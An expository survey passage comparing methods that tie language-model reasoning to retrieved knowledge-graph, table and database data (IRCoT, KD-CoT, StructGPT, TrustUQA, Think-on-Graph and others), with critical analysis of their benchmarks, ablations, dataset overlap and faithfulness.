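In ReAct, the model decides what to search for. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2022) introduces IRCoT, which instead uses each new sentence of the chain as the search query. This helps when the question itself is a poor query. For example, one question asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured, but the page about the ride doesn't say. Once the model has written that Mack Rides built it, that sentence can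 retrieve a page about the company.

A manual check covered GPT-3's chains for 40 questions from each of four datasets. Compared with a single search at the start, IRCoT reduced the number of chains with a factual error by 50% on HotpotQA and 40% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

IRCoT uses one chain of thought to guide its searches and another to explain its answer. The model generates the second chain after the last search, using all the collected paragraphs, because taking the answer from the first chain worked less well. On one of the four question sets, much better retrieval did not improve GPT-3's answers. Trivedi and colleagues suspect that the relevant facts were already stored in GPT-3.

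### The loop on the Nutbush question

Wang and colleagues object that ReAct simply pastes in sentences from a Wikipedia page. KD-CoT returns a short answer to each sub-question instead. ChatGPT does the reasoning, and three smaller models do the checking. Applied to the Nutbush City Limits question, the loop works like this:

1. A program finds the most similar question in a collection of example chains and puts that one example in the prompt.
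2. ChatGPT writes a thought, a sub-question such as "Who composed Nutbush City Limits?", and its own answer to the sub-question.
3. The retriever fetches 100 passages for the sub-question. Some come from Wikipedia and some from Freebase, which Wang and colleagues flattened into text by stringing together all the triples around an entity.
4. The reader, a T5 model with 770 million parameters, encodes each passage together with the sub-question. It then draws on all 100 encodings to propose an answer.
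5. The verifier, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, compares ChatGPT's answer with the reader's. It picks one, or rejects both and writes its own.
6. The verifier's answer replaces ChatGPT's, and ChatGPT continues the chain from there. With "Tina Turner" in place, it can ask for the children of Ike and Tina Turner.
7. The loop ends when ChatGPT writes its final answer, which the system does not check.

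Wang and colleagues deliberately do not correct the final answer, because they want to supervise the reasoning rather than the result. But the two are hard to separate. In the Nutbush chain, the last sub-question already asks for the children, and the final answer only repeats the reply. In both WebQSP cases they print, a sub-question restates the whole question. One asks which episode of *How I Met Your Mother* features Carrie Underwood. ChatGPT named two episodes, the checking system replaced them with a third, "Hooked", and ChatGPT gave that as its final answer. For such questions, correcting an intermediate step amounts to answering the question. Such questions are common in WebQSP, where about two thirds of the questions need only one hop, according to *Simple Is Effective* (Li, Miao and Li, 2024).

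The verifier also weakens the link to the retrieved facts, because it receives only the question and the two proposed answers, without the 100 passages. It therefore has to choose between the two answers based on its parametric knowledge or on which one sounds more plausible.

In one example, the question is which Mediterranean country has a Zonguldak Province, and the candidate answers are "Maldives" and "South African". The verifier replied that neither was correct and that the answer should be Turkey. Turkey is correct, but the answer did not come from a retrieved passage. The finished chain does not show whether a sub-answer came from ChatGPT's memory, a passage or the verifier's memory, so "Turkey" would look the same as an answer that the reader had found in Freebase. The chain therefore does not offer data support in the full sense, which requires a named source.

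### How the examples and training data are made

Wang and colleagues wrote a few example chains by hand and had ChatGPT produce the rest. For each training question, their program picks the most similar example collected so far and prompts ChatGPT for a new chain, giving it the correct answer as a hint. If the chain ends in the correct answer, the program adds it to the collection as a possible example for other questions. It retries the remaining questions for up to five rounds. This produced chains for 2,888 of 3,098 WebQSP training questions and 26,695 of 27,625 from CWQ. The program checks only the final answer, so a chain that names the wrong composer but the right sons would pass.

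The chains also help train the retriever to find useful passages. For each training question, a program runs a keyword search using the original question, the last sub-question from the chain, and the correct answer. Among the top 100 results, passages that mention both an entity from the questions and an answer count as good matches, while those that mention only one count as misleading. If no passage mentions both, one that contains only the answer counts as a good match.

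In the Nutbush case, the last sub-question adds the name Tina Turner, which the original question lacks, so a passage about Tina Turner and her son Ronnie would count as a good match even if it never mentions the song. This is a sensible use of a chain, and it does not require the chain to be faithful in either sense.

After this training, the retriever's top 100 passages included an answer for 95.4% of WebQSP questions and 81.3% of CWQ questions, compared with 91.6% and 71.4% for an earlier retriever of the same design.

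### Results

The table gives the main scores. "Similar example" means the program chose the example chain to suit the question, and "fixed examples" means it used only the handwritten ones.

| Method | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chain of thought, fixed examples | 50.3 | 34.0 |
| ChatGPT, sub-questions and answers, fixed examples | 56.6 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT, sub-questions and answers, similar example | 60.6 | 50.6 |
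| KD-CoT | 68.6 | 55.7 |
| KD-CoT without the retriever and reader | 66.8 | 49.2 |
| KD-CoT without the verifier | 59.9 | 49.2 |
| Retriever and reader alone | 73.7 | 50.5 |

KD-CoT outperforms ChatGPT with a similar example by a net 8.0 points on WebQSP and 5.1 on CWQ. On WebQSP, the loop corrected ChatGPT's answers to 13.5% of the questions but gave wrong answers to 5.8% that ChatGPT had answered correctly. On CWQ, it corrected 10.6% and introduced errors in 5.4%, or roughly one new error for every two corrections.

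The choice of example mattered as much as the loop. Choosing a similar example instead of a fixed one added 4.0 points on WebQSP and 8.2 on CWQ, more than all the checking added there. For a CWQ question about a film Ron Howard worked on, the chosen example was about another film he directed. An example this close may give the model more than a format to follow. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for ReAct on planning tasks, where the gains came from examples that resembled the task rather than from alternating thoughts with actions.

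Even in 2023, KD-CoT trailed an earlier system, DecAF, which Wang and colleagues cite as scoring 80.7 on WebQSP and 67.0 on CWQ. *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2026) reports 85.3 and 70.1 with an open model of 8 billion parameters, and *Efficient LLM-based Subgraph Retrieval for Multi-Hop Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2026) reports 78.9 and 73.5. The first 2026 system had an easier search because it explored a small part of Freebase supplied with each question. KD-CoT is now of interest for what its ablations, the runs with a component removed, show about this way of correcting a chain.

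### Retrieval or a trained verifier?

On WebQSP, KD-CoT achieves most of its gain without retrieval. It scores 66.8 without the retriever and reader, which accounts for 6.2 of the 8.0 points gained. That run uses no retrieved passages, so any corrected fact must come from the verifier's own weights. Retrieval adds the other 1.8 points, or about 30 of 1,639 questions.

Retrieval without the verifier scores slightly lower than no checking (59.9 versus 60.6). The reader's answers evidently replaced about as many correct answers as wrong ones.

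On CWQ, by contrast, the two components together raise ChatGPT's score from 50.6 with no checking to 55.7. Removing either one brings the score down to 49.2, which is worse than no checking. The retrieved answers do seem to matter here, provided that something filters them.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same Llama 2 model to answer the benchmark questions directly, without a chain or retrieval, and its scores help explain the difference. It scored 63.8 on WebQSP, better than ChatGPT with a similar example, and 48.4 on CWQ, slightly worse than ChatGPT. The verifier was trained differently, to judge pairs of answers, but this result suggests how much a Llama 2 model can learn from these datasets. A verifier with that knowledge should improve ChatGPT's answers on WebQSP and improve them only slightly, if at all, on CWQ, which is what happened in the run without retrieval.

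Training on the benchmark works well even without retrieval. A 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 with no access to Freebase or Wikipedia scored 50.5 on CWQ after direct fine-tuning. The retriever and reader also scored 50.5, using 100 passages per question.

On WebQSP, the retriever and reader alone score 73.7 when given the original question, five points higher than the full system with ChatGPT and the verifier. Wang and colleagues attribute their system's shortfall against the best methods partly to the reader's limited accuracy, but that cannot explain why the full system does worse than its own reader. One likely reason is that ChatGPT rewords the question, while the reader was trained on the original wording. ChatGPT also tends to add unnecessary steps. Accuracy on WebQSP was highest after the first round of checking.

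On CWQ, the full system beats both ChatGPT and the retriever-reader by about five points. Wang and colleagues prefer the explanation that correcting an early step lets the later steps succeed. Accuracy on CWQ rose with each round, which supports this explanation.

But the gain could also come from combining two sources that are each right about half the time and make different mistakes. One control would be to have ChatGPT and the reader each answer the whole question, then have the verifier choose between their final answers. If that also scored around 55, there would be little reason to correct the chain step by step. Wang and colleagues do not report this control.

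### Overlap between the question sets

Wang and colleagues trained the retriever and reader on WebQSP and CWQ together to avoid processing so many passages twice. This is a problem because the two datasets overlap. Li, Miao and Li found that more than half of the WebQSP test questions, or variants of them, appear in the CWQ training set, and vice versa.

The overlap arises because each simple question served as a seed for several questions in CWQ. At first, questions from the same seed could appear in both the training and test sets. *Repartitioning of the ComplexWebQuestions Dataset* (2018) gives the example of a seed question about who was president of Pakistan in 1980. A model trained on one question made from this seed can learn to link "Pakistan" and "1980" with Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, and then answer another without any reasoning. The new partition divides the seeds at random and keeps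 all questions from one seed in the same set, which prevents leaks within CWQ. But a seed from the WebQSP test set can still produce training questions for CWQ.

KD-CoT is particularly exposed to this because its loop reverses how CWQ questions were built. Once ChatGPT has replaced "the woman who composed Nutbush City Limits" with Tina Turner, it next asks for the children of Ike and Tina Turner, which is probably very close to the seed question. If that seed is in the WebQSP training set, the reader has already trained on its answer. A correct reply then shows that the decomposition worked, but the reader may have remembered the answer rather than found it in a passage.

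Nobody has measured how much the overlap helped KD-CoT, but *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), which trains a model to plan paths through Freebase, gives a rough idea. Training on both sets instead of one raised its WebQSP score from 81.5 to 85.7 and its CWQ score from 59.1 to 62.6. Some of that gain may come from having more training data, but an effect of about four points would be large compared with KD-CoT's total improvement of 8.0 points on WebQSP and 5.1 on CWQ.

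### What counts as correct

KD-CoT's scores are labelled Hits@1, but Wang and colleagues found it difficult to extract a single top answer from ChatGPT's output, so they counted a reply as correct if it contained the official answer. A reply to the Nutbush question could name Ronnie Turner among several wrong people and still pass. Li and colleagues point out that several competing systems use the same lenient measure under the same label, and *RouterKGQA* (2026) reports that definitions are still inconsistent. F1, which penalises missing and superfluous answers, also improved on WebQSP, from 47.8 to 52.5, so longer replies alone don't explain the gain on that dataset.

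Under the rule, an attempt also fails if ChatGPT breaks the format and the program cannot extract a sub-question. Some of the remaining errors may therefore be formatting failures.

Wang and colleagues may also have reported CWQ scores on the validation set instead of the test set. They list 3,519 test questions, but according to *TRACE* (2026), that is the size of the standard validation set, and the test set has 3,531. If they used the validation questions, their own comparisons still hold, but comparisons with other systems' CWQ scores are less exact.

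The official answers are a bigger worry. For *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked 100 WebQSP examples and 300 CWQ examples by hand, and judged only 52% and 49.3% of them correct. For instance, the official answer to who is president of Peru "now" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, and the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis is 2005. The samples were small, and Zhang and colleagues also counted badly posed questions as faults. Still, when KD-CoT "corrects" an answer, this only means that the new answer matches the benchmark's.

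### Two hallucinations reconsidered

Wang and colleagues introduce their paper with an answer that appears to need such a correction. ChatGPT was asked for the head coach of the team that won the 2009 AFC Championship Game, one of the two semi-finals of American professional football. It named the Indianapolis Colts and their coach, Jim Caldwell, and Wang and colleagues present this as a hallucination.

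The Colts, with Caldwell as head coach, won the championship game of the 2009 season by beating the New York Jets 30–17, but they played it on January 24, 2010. The game played in January 2009 belonged to the 2008 season, and the Pittsburgh Steelers won it under Mike Tomlin. ChatGPT's answer was therefore right if 2009 means the season, but wrong if it means the calendar year, which the benchmark presumably uses. Replacing the Colts with the Steelers would make the answer match, but by changing the interpretation of the date rather than removing an invented fact.

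A second case concerns the governor of Arizona in 2009 who had breast cancer. ChatGPT's first sub-question asked only who was governor in 2009, and it answered Jan Brewer. The system replaced her with Janet Napolitano, which changed the final answer. Brewer succeeded Napolitano in January 2009, so ChatGPT's first answer was true but incomplete, and nothing in the sub-question favored Napolitano. Either the choice was lucky or the reader or verifier had learned it from a similar training question.

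The corrected chain then states that Napolitano was suffering from breast cancer in 2009, although she was treated for it in 2000. The chain gives the right answer but includes this false step, and Wang and colleagues offer it as an example of faithful reasoning.

Wang et al. acknowledge that ChatGPT can still hallucinate reasoning after KD-CoT has corrected its sub-answers, but they did not count such steps, so how often this happens is unknown. Their evidence consists of answer scores and a few chosen cases, whereas Yao et al. and Trivedi et al. read samples of their own chains and recorded the factual errors.

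The loop could also have provided evidence about process faithfulness, because each correction changes a written step and lets the model continue. About half of the sub-answers changed in each round. If Wang and colleagues had recorded how often the final answer changed when a sub-answer did, they would have had thousands of tests of whether ChatGPT relied on its chain. They report only the share of answers that switched between right and wrong, 19.3% on WebQSP and 16.0% on CWQ. Those switches suggest that some answers depended on the corrected steps, but the paper doesn't report how often ChatGPT received a new fact and kept its old answer.

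## StructGPT: reading data through fixed queries, then reasoning

KD-CoT has ChatGPT answer each sub-question from memory and then replaces the answer if a checking system disagrees. *StructGPT* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) leaves out the recalled answer. A program fetches a small piece of the data, the model selects the relevant parts, and the program uses that selection to fetch the next piece. This is meant to separate reading from reasoning, so that the model only has to reason over what the program returns.

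Jiang and colleagues had the model read data through fixed queries because a database or knowledge graph is usually far too large for a prompt, and because language models handle its special formats less well than ordinary text. StructGPT works through prompts alone, without training. The researchers tested it with ChatGPT and with Davinci-003, another OpenAI model of the time.

### Seven functions and one cycle

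The program can read the data only through these functions:

| Data | Function | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | Extract_Neighbor_Relations(*e*) | The names of all relations attached to entity *e* |
| Knowledge graph | Extract_Triples(*e*, {*r*}) | All triples that start from *e* and use one of the selected relations |
| Table | Extract_Column_Name(*T*) | The names of all columns in table *T* |
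| Table | Extract_Columns(*T*, {*c*}) | The contents of the selected columns |
| Table | Extract_SubTable(*T*, {*c*}, {*j*}) | The selected columns, for the selected rows only |
| Database | Extract_Table&Column_Name(*D*) | The names of all tables in database *D* and of their columns |
| Database | Extract_Tables_Information({*T*}) | The columns of the selected tables, and the foreign keys, which link rows in one table to rows in another |

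Each function call is part of a cycle with three steps:

1. The program calls a function on what it has so far, such as an entity or a list of columns.
2. It turns the result into a line of text.
3. The model reads the text and either selects the items most relevant to the question or produces the final result.

The program fixes the order of the calls, so the model cannot choose a function or go back to an earlier one. It only decides which relations, columns, rows or tables go into the next call.

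### Three examples

The main example in the paper is about the schooling of the novelist Harper Lee. An existing tool has already matched her name to an entity in Freebase. The calls then run as follows:

1. The program calls Extract_Neighbor_Relations(Harper Lee). The result includes "birthplace", "residence" and "education".
2. The program lists these relations in a prompt and tells the model to give only one relevant relation from the list. The model writes "education".
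3. The program calls Extract_Triples(Harper Lee, {education}), which returns the triples that link her to places where she studied.
4. The program puts those triples in a second prompt and asks for a single answer entity. The model writes "Monroe County High School".

Lee also studied at the University of Alabama, so the last step can involve a real choice between true triples.

For questions with more hops, the model judges after each round whether it has enough information. If not, the program repeats the two calls, starting from the entities it has just reached, such as Tina Turner in the Nutbush City Limits question.

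A table takes three calls. Suppose a table of early Olympic Games has columns for the year, the city and the number of nations, and the question is which city hosted the Games in 1900. The program first lists the three column names, and the model selects "year" and "city". The program then fetches those columns and writes them out in this form:

- row 1: (year, 1896), (city, Athens)
- row 2: (year, 1900), (city, Paris)
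- row 3: (year, 1904), (city, St. Louis)

The model selects row 2. The third call returns only "row 2: (year, 1900), (city, Paris)", and the model answers "Paris". In the paper's own table example, the model selects the columns "District" and "Incumbent", then the eighth row, and answers "19th".

To answer a question about dogs from a database, the model selects the tables Dogs and Breeds from a list of table names. The program returns their columns and foreign keys, and the model writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The database runs the query and computes the answer, so the model never sees the records.

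### What the scores compare

The table shows ChatGPT's scores on all ten sets of questions. MetaQA consists of questions about films and has its own small knowledge graph. WTQ and WikiSQL contain questions about single tables. In TabFact, the model must judge whether a statement agrees with a table, and in the three Spider sets it must write SQL queries. The first two columns of scores are for prompts without worked examples.

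| Question set | ChatGPT alone | With StructGPT | Gain | With StructGPT and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | 61.2 | 72.6 | 11.4 | 69.6 |
| MetaQA, one hop | 61.9 | 94.2 | 32.3 | 97.1 |
| MetaQA, two hops | 31.0 | 93.9 | 62.9 | 97.3 |
| MetaQA, three hops | 43.2 | 80.2 | 37.0 | 87.0 |
| WTQ | 43.3 | 48.4 | 5.1 | 52.2 |
| WikiSQL | 51.6 | 54.4 | 2.8 | 65.6 |
| TabFact | 82.9 | 87.1 | 4.2 | 87.6 |
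| Spider | 70.1 | 74.8 | 4.7 | 77.8 |
| Spider-SYN (with synonyms) | 58.6 | 62.0 | 3.4 | 64.0 |
| Spider-Realistic (column names not mentioned) | 63.4 | 70.3 | 6.9 | 72.0 |

The gains on graphs are much larger than the others, but there ChatGPT alone had no access to the graph and had to answer from memory. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of having the data from the benefit of reading them in StructGPT's way. Jiang and colleagues could have separated the two by giving ChatGPT triples from a simple search and asking for the answer in one step. Without that control, the 37-point gain on three-hop film questions mainly shows that access to a film database helps ChatGPT answer them.

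Oddly, ChatGPT alone did better on three-hop questions than on two-hop ones. This is probably because many three-hop questions in MetaQA have a long list of correct answers, such as all the genres of a director's other films. An answer counts as correct if it matches any of them, so a guess has a good chance of being right.

ChatGPT alone did receive the data for tables, and the names and foreign keys for databases. The gains of 2.8 to 6.9 points on these tasks are therefore better evidence that narrowing down the material before the model answers helps. The database comparison is the cleanest. Jiang and colleagues made no special provision for tables too long for the prompt, so some of the gain on tables may come from avoiding that problem.

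Narrowing can also lower scores. Davinci-003 scored 80.7 on TabFact with the full table but only 76.5 with StructGPT, although Jiang and colleagues write that their method consistently improves both models on all three table sets. They do not explain the drop. A statement about a total or the highest value in a column can depend on every row, so a model that selects too few rows loses evidence. With 32 worked examples in the prompt, Davinci-003 reached 87.3, which suggests that it could learn to select better. On WebQSP, however, worked examples lowered the scores of both models.

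The underlying model mattered as much as the method. These scores come from the June 2023 version of ChatGPT. The August version alone scored 75.2 on Spider, slightly more than the June version with StructGPT, and adding StructGPT raised its score by only 1.9 points. On WebQSP and WTQ, however, StructGPT's gains were larger with the August version, at 13.2 and 9.3 points.

### How a chain of true facts goes wrong

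Jiang and colleagues manually classified 100 failures from each of WebQSP, WTQ and Spider. Each was a selection error (the model did not pick the relevant information), a reasoning error (it had the information but drew the wrong result from it), a hallucination (its result was inconsistent with the information), a format error, or something else.

On WebQSP, 74% of the failures were selection errors. Freebase has thousands of relations, many with similar meanings. On Spider, 62% were reasoning errors, in which the model had the right tables but wrote the wrong SQL. Failures on the table questions were spread fairly evenly over selection, reasoning and format errors.

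If the model selects the wrong relation, its chain can agree with the data at every step and still reach a wrong answer. For example, Nguyen and colleagues' audit includes the question of where Rihanna was raised, and the official answer is Saint Michael. Suppose a model using StructGPT selects the relation for nationality instead of one for places where she has lived. The program returns (Rihanna, nationality, Barbados), and the model answers "Barbados". The answer repeats a true triple exactly, but it is wrong because the triple is irrelevant to where she was raised.

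The fixed order makes such mistakes hard to undo. After the model selects a wrong relation, the program fetches triples for that relation only, so the model never receives the ones it needed. Even if it identifies "Barbados" as a poor answer, it has no function for trying another relation.

These failures are also evidence against the view that chains of thought go wrong mainly because the model lacks facts. With StructGPT and no examples, ChatGPT failed on 27.4% of WebQSP questions. If the sampled failures are typical of that run, it selected the wrong information on about a fifth of all questions, even though the program could look up any relation in Freebase. Access to the graph raised the score, but the model then had to recognise which fact it needed.

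### What the model sees and what it uses

In describing their method, Jiang and colleagues assume that the model has to rely on the evidence in the data. Their experiments measure only whether the final answers are correct and don't test process faithfulness, so this assumption remains untested.

The design does guarantee that the relation the model selects affects which data it reads next, because that relation goes into the next call. If the model had written "residence" instead of "education", the program would have fetched different triples. In this respect, the record of calls is better evidence than an ordinary chain of thought, in which a written step may have no effect on what follows.

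StructGPT restricts what the model sees of the data, but it doesn't force the model to take its answer from the triples it receives. A model that learned in training where Harper Lee went to school can write "Monroe County High School" without using them. It can even choose the "education" relation because it expects that relation to lead to the answer it already has in mind. The record would look the same whether or not the answer came from the triples.

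This is a realistic possibility on WebQSP, where ChatGPT answered 61.2% of the questions correctly from memory and 72.6% with StructGPT. At least 33.8% of all questions (61.2 + 72.6 − 100) must therefore have been answered correctly both ways, which is at least about 47% of StructGPT's correct answers. Jiang and colleagues' error analysis does not measure how often the model relied on memory, because it covers only wrong answers, and a correct answer produced without using the triples counted as a success.

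One way to find out is to change the data. If the program returned a false school for Harper Lee, a model that relied on the triples would repeat the false name. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, ran this kind of test on tables, though not with StructGPT. They made a second version of a football transfer database with the same structure but false values, such as false capitals, club countries and birth dates. They wrote 214 questions that could be asked of both versions. Each prompt contained the necessary tables and an instruction to use only those. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with the real and the altered values for three of their ten models.

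| Model | Lookup in one table (real / altered) | Lookup across tables (real / altered) | Comparing, counting or ordering by date (real / altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 98.4 / 100 | 94.9 / 88.6 | 94.6 / 89.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100 / 100 | 94.9 / 84.8 | 77.0 / 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88.5 / 68.9 | 78.5 / 35.4 | 40.5 / 31.1 |

When GPT-5.4 Mini only had to read one cell, it followed the table even where the table was false. Its score fell by 10 points when it had to combine tables, and by 19 points on the hardest questions. Wang and Liu read the explanations for the changed answers and found that the models often justified them with real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table.

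The gaps for GPT-5.4 Mini are 8 and 14 questions, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Wang and Liu did not count how many of the wrong answers matched the real-world value, or test what the models knew without the tables. Some of the errors may be ordinary mistakes. But the same questions were easier with the real values, and memory is the most obvious reason.

The result is partly encouraging for StructGPT. Before the model answers a question about a graph or table, the program has often reduced the data to a few triples or rows, so the last step is close to a simple lookup. If models follow the data most closely in lookups, this narrowing may make the answer more dependent on the data as well as more accurate. Nobody has tested this on StructGPT, and the Llama model shows that a weaker model can answer from memory even when it only has to look up a single cell.

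### Letting a query produce the answer

In *TrustUQA*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe StructGPT as an example of a method whose answers cannot be fully trusted. The model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the retrieved evidence, which then serves only as a plausible citation. They propose having the model write a query and a program compute the answer. StructGPT already does this for databases, and they extend it to tables and graphs.

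For the Harper Lee question, the model would write something like get_information(head_entity = Harper Lee, relation = education). A program replaces the names with the most similar ones in the data, translates the request by fixed rules and runs it. The result is used as the answer. Since the model does not write the answer itself, this mostly prevents it from answering directly from memory.

A model can still rely on memory when it writes a query. Asked about the children of the woman who composed Nutbush City Limits, it could skip looking up the song and query the children of Tina Turner. The query would return true facts, but the composer's identity would have come from the model's weights. A reader could see this because the query would contain her name and not the song's. Queries also don't prevent selection errors. If the model queries Rihanna's nationality when the question requires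 a different fact, the program will still return Barbados.

With GPT-3.5, TrustUQA scored 83.5 on WebQSP and 85.9 on WikiSQL, compared with 69.6 and 65.6 for StructGPT with examples. Much of the difference on WebQSP comes from TrustUQA picking examples that resemble the question. Without this, its score falls to 75.1, only 2.5 points above the 72.6 that StructGPT reached without examples. TrustUQA also takes a vote over five attempts.

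On WTQ, TrustUQA did worse than StructGPT (44.2 compared with 52.2). For a question about how many times a race was held in August, the program matched "August" to only one of the two August dates in the table. On 30.7% of the WTQ questions, the model's query included an operation the program did not support, such as comparing two scores. The program then used the model to get the result, and accuracy on those questions was only 11.4%. A strict query language makes the source of an answer clearer, but it does not cover every question people ask about a table.

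### Agents that choose their own queries

StructGPT's basic arrangement, in which a model uses tools to read the data, is now common, but the fixed order of calls has mostly disappeared. In *KG-Agent* (2024), a successor for graphs with the same lead author, the model itself chooses which tool to use next. *TableMind* (2025) goes further for tables by training a model, partly through reinforcement learning, to write and run its own programs, check the intermediate results and revise its reasoning.

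*FlexSQL* (2026) describes a database agent that can browse the tables, inspect values and run code at any point. In one example, the right filter is a list of codes from MS-01 to MS-09, which the agent can only find by looking at the data. StructGPT's database functions return names and foreign keys, so a model using them would have to guess the codes. The FlexSQL agent can also change its choice of table when it detects an error, while a model in StructGPT cannot undo a wrong selection.

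Some newer systems keep more of StructGPT's separation between reading data and reasoning. *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) uses one agent to reason about the question and request data, and another to turn each request into SQL or Python and return a small table. *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (2026) limits the agent to one exploration tool and a single SQL query at the end, to keep errors from spreading.

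OpenAI's experience with its own data agent supports some of each approach. Xu, Suresh and Tang (2026) report in *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* that overlapping tools confused the agent, so they reduced the number of tools. They also found that detailed instructions about how to proceed made results worse, because questions that look alike often need different steps. They give no figures for either finding. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, investigates when a query returns no rows and tries again. With each answer, it summarizes its assumptions and steps and links to the query results, so employees can check the supporting data directly. However, the summary is a model's account of its own work, and the links do not show that the summary is complete.

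Choosing the right data seems to be less of a problem for current database agents. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 104 questions, each of which required data from at least two databases. The best agent succeeded in 57% of attempts. About 90% of the wrong answers came from a bad plan or faulty code, and the rest from choosing the wrong data. StructGPT's failures on WebQSP showed the opposite pattern, but most of the databases in this test have only a few tables, whereas Freebase has thousands of relations. On Spider, StructGPT's failures were also mostly reasoning errors.

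Spider no longer separates good systems from one another, since the best reach 91.2%. Ma and colleagues cite an audit of two newer sets of database questions, which found errors in 52.8% of the questions in a version of BIRD and 62.8% of those in a version of Spider 2.0.

Models have also memorised some of the tests. *LuthorSQL* (Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 questions from BIRD's training set, Spider-Realistic and a third set, with no information about the tables or columns. The model reproduced between 48% and 92% of the official SQL queries word for word. A correct query on these sets is therefore weak evidence that the model worked it out from the database, even though the answer comes from running the query.

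When Opus could explore the database with a tool, it did not seem to need this memory. Its accuracy held up after Memon and colleagues changed every name in the test databases. It also correctly answered 97.4% of 227 new questions about databases published after its training ended, and it must have read those answers from the data because it could not have memorised them. On the familiar databases, it could have either recalled the answers or read them from the data.

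## Making the reasoning a path in the graph

Some graph methods tie the answer to the data by making the reasoning a path through the graph. Each step is then a triple that anyone can look up, and the model cannot invent one. If chains of thought go wrong because the model lacks facts, this should fix them.

Three designs make the model's reasoning a path in the graph. Think-on-Graph has the model search for a path one hop at a time. Reasoning on Graphs has it plan the relations in advance. Graph-constrained Reasoning stops it from writing any path that is not in the graph.

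### Searching one hop at a time

StructGPT cannot return to a relation it has passed over. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Think-on-Graph*, reduce this risk with beam search, which keeps the few best candidates at each hop and drops the rest. Their method needs no training, and in the main experiments it keeps three paths for up to three hops:

1. The model picks out the entities in the question, which serve as starting points in the graph.
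2. The program fetches the names of all relations attached to each entity, and the model selects the three most promising.
3. The program follows those relations to new entities, and the model again selects the three best.
4. The model judges whether the paths contain enough to answer the question. If they do, it writes the answer. If not, the program returns to step 2 from the new entities.
5. If three hops have not produced enough evidence, the model answers from memory.

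A question can take up to 22 calls to the model, though the average was 11.2 on WebQSP and 14.3 on CWQ.

In the paper's main example, the question concerns the majority party in the country that has Canberra as its capital. The first hop leads from Canberra to Australia. The graph has no "majority party" relation for Australia, so a direct query would return nothing. The search instead continues through "prime minister", which gives this path:

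- (Canberra, capital of, Australia)
- (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese)

The path ends there, and the model supplies Albanese's party from its own knowledge. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage over ordinary queries because the model can fill gaps in the graph, but it also means that the path doesn't include the fact that answers the question.

About 20% of correct answers on three question sets relied on the model's knowledge alone, and another 7% combined it with the paths. For example, one question was which state is home to the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The search found the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model added Pennsylvania.

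Sun and colleagues also compared the relations in the paths with those in the official queries. For about 21% of correct answers, the path and the query shared no relations, which the researchers interpret as the discovery of new routes to the answer. In some of these cases, the search may instead have found nothing useful and the model answered from memory.

A single path would be the easiest to check, but it was less accurate than an ordinary chain of thought with no graph. When the search kept only the best path at each hop, accuracy was 46.1% on WebQSP and 30.1% on CWQ, while ChatGPT with chain of thought alone scored 62.0% and 37.6%.

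### Planning the relations first

*Reasoning on Graphs* trains a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to plan complete sequences of relations before a program searches the graph. The model reads the question and writes three of these sequences. The program starts at the entity in the question, follows each sequence and collects every matching path. The model then reads them all and writes the answer. Relations change less often than facts, so the same plan can retrieve up-to-date facts.

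One question asks what type of government the country with Northern District has. With the relation names in plain words, a plan and the path it retrieves look like this:

- Plan: administrative division of → form of government
- Path: Northern District → administrative division of → Israel → form of government → parliamentary system

When asked the same question without the graph, ChatGPT replied that it needed to know which country was meant. The paper attributes this to a lack of knowledge. But the experiment assumes that entities in the question are already linked to the graph, so the path method started from the Israeli district and did not have to work out which place the name meant.

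To train the planner, a program finds the shortest paths in the graph between the entity in each training question and the correct answer. Let *Z*\* be the set of relation sequences along those paths, and *P*(*z* | *q*) the probability that the model gives to sequence *z* for question *q*. Training minimises

*L* = −(1/|*Z*\*|) Σ log *P*(*z* | *q*), summed over every *z* in *Z*\*.

The paper calls these sequences faithful plans, so a plan is faithful if it connects the question to the right answer in the graph, whether or not its relations mean what the question asks. The trained model also generates plans that clearly don't fit the question. When asked where Edgar Allan Poe died, it generates three plans, one of which follows the relation for his place of birth.

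### Ruling out paths that the graph lacks

A planner that writes relations freely can write a sequence that does not exist. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-constrained Reasoning*, cite an analysis that put hallucination errors in Reasoning on Graphs, an earlier method by the same lead author, at 33%. Their new method makes such errors impossible within the path:

1. The program collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and writes each one as text.
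2. It splits the texts into tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and stores them in a prefix tree, where texts that begin alike share a branch.
3. A Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, trained for this task, writes a path. At every token, the program blocks anything that would leave the tree.
4. When the path is complete, the program lifts the restriction and the model writes a tentative answer. Beam search produces ten paths in this way, each with its own answer.
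5. A second, general model, such as ChatGPT, reads the ten paths and tentative answers and writes the final answer.

The program multiplies the model's probability for the next token *w*ᵢ by *C*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁). This factor is 1 if the text up to and including *w*ᵢ is the beginning of a stored path, and 0 otherwise.

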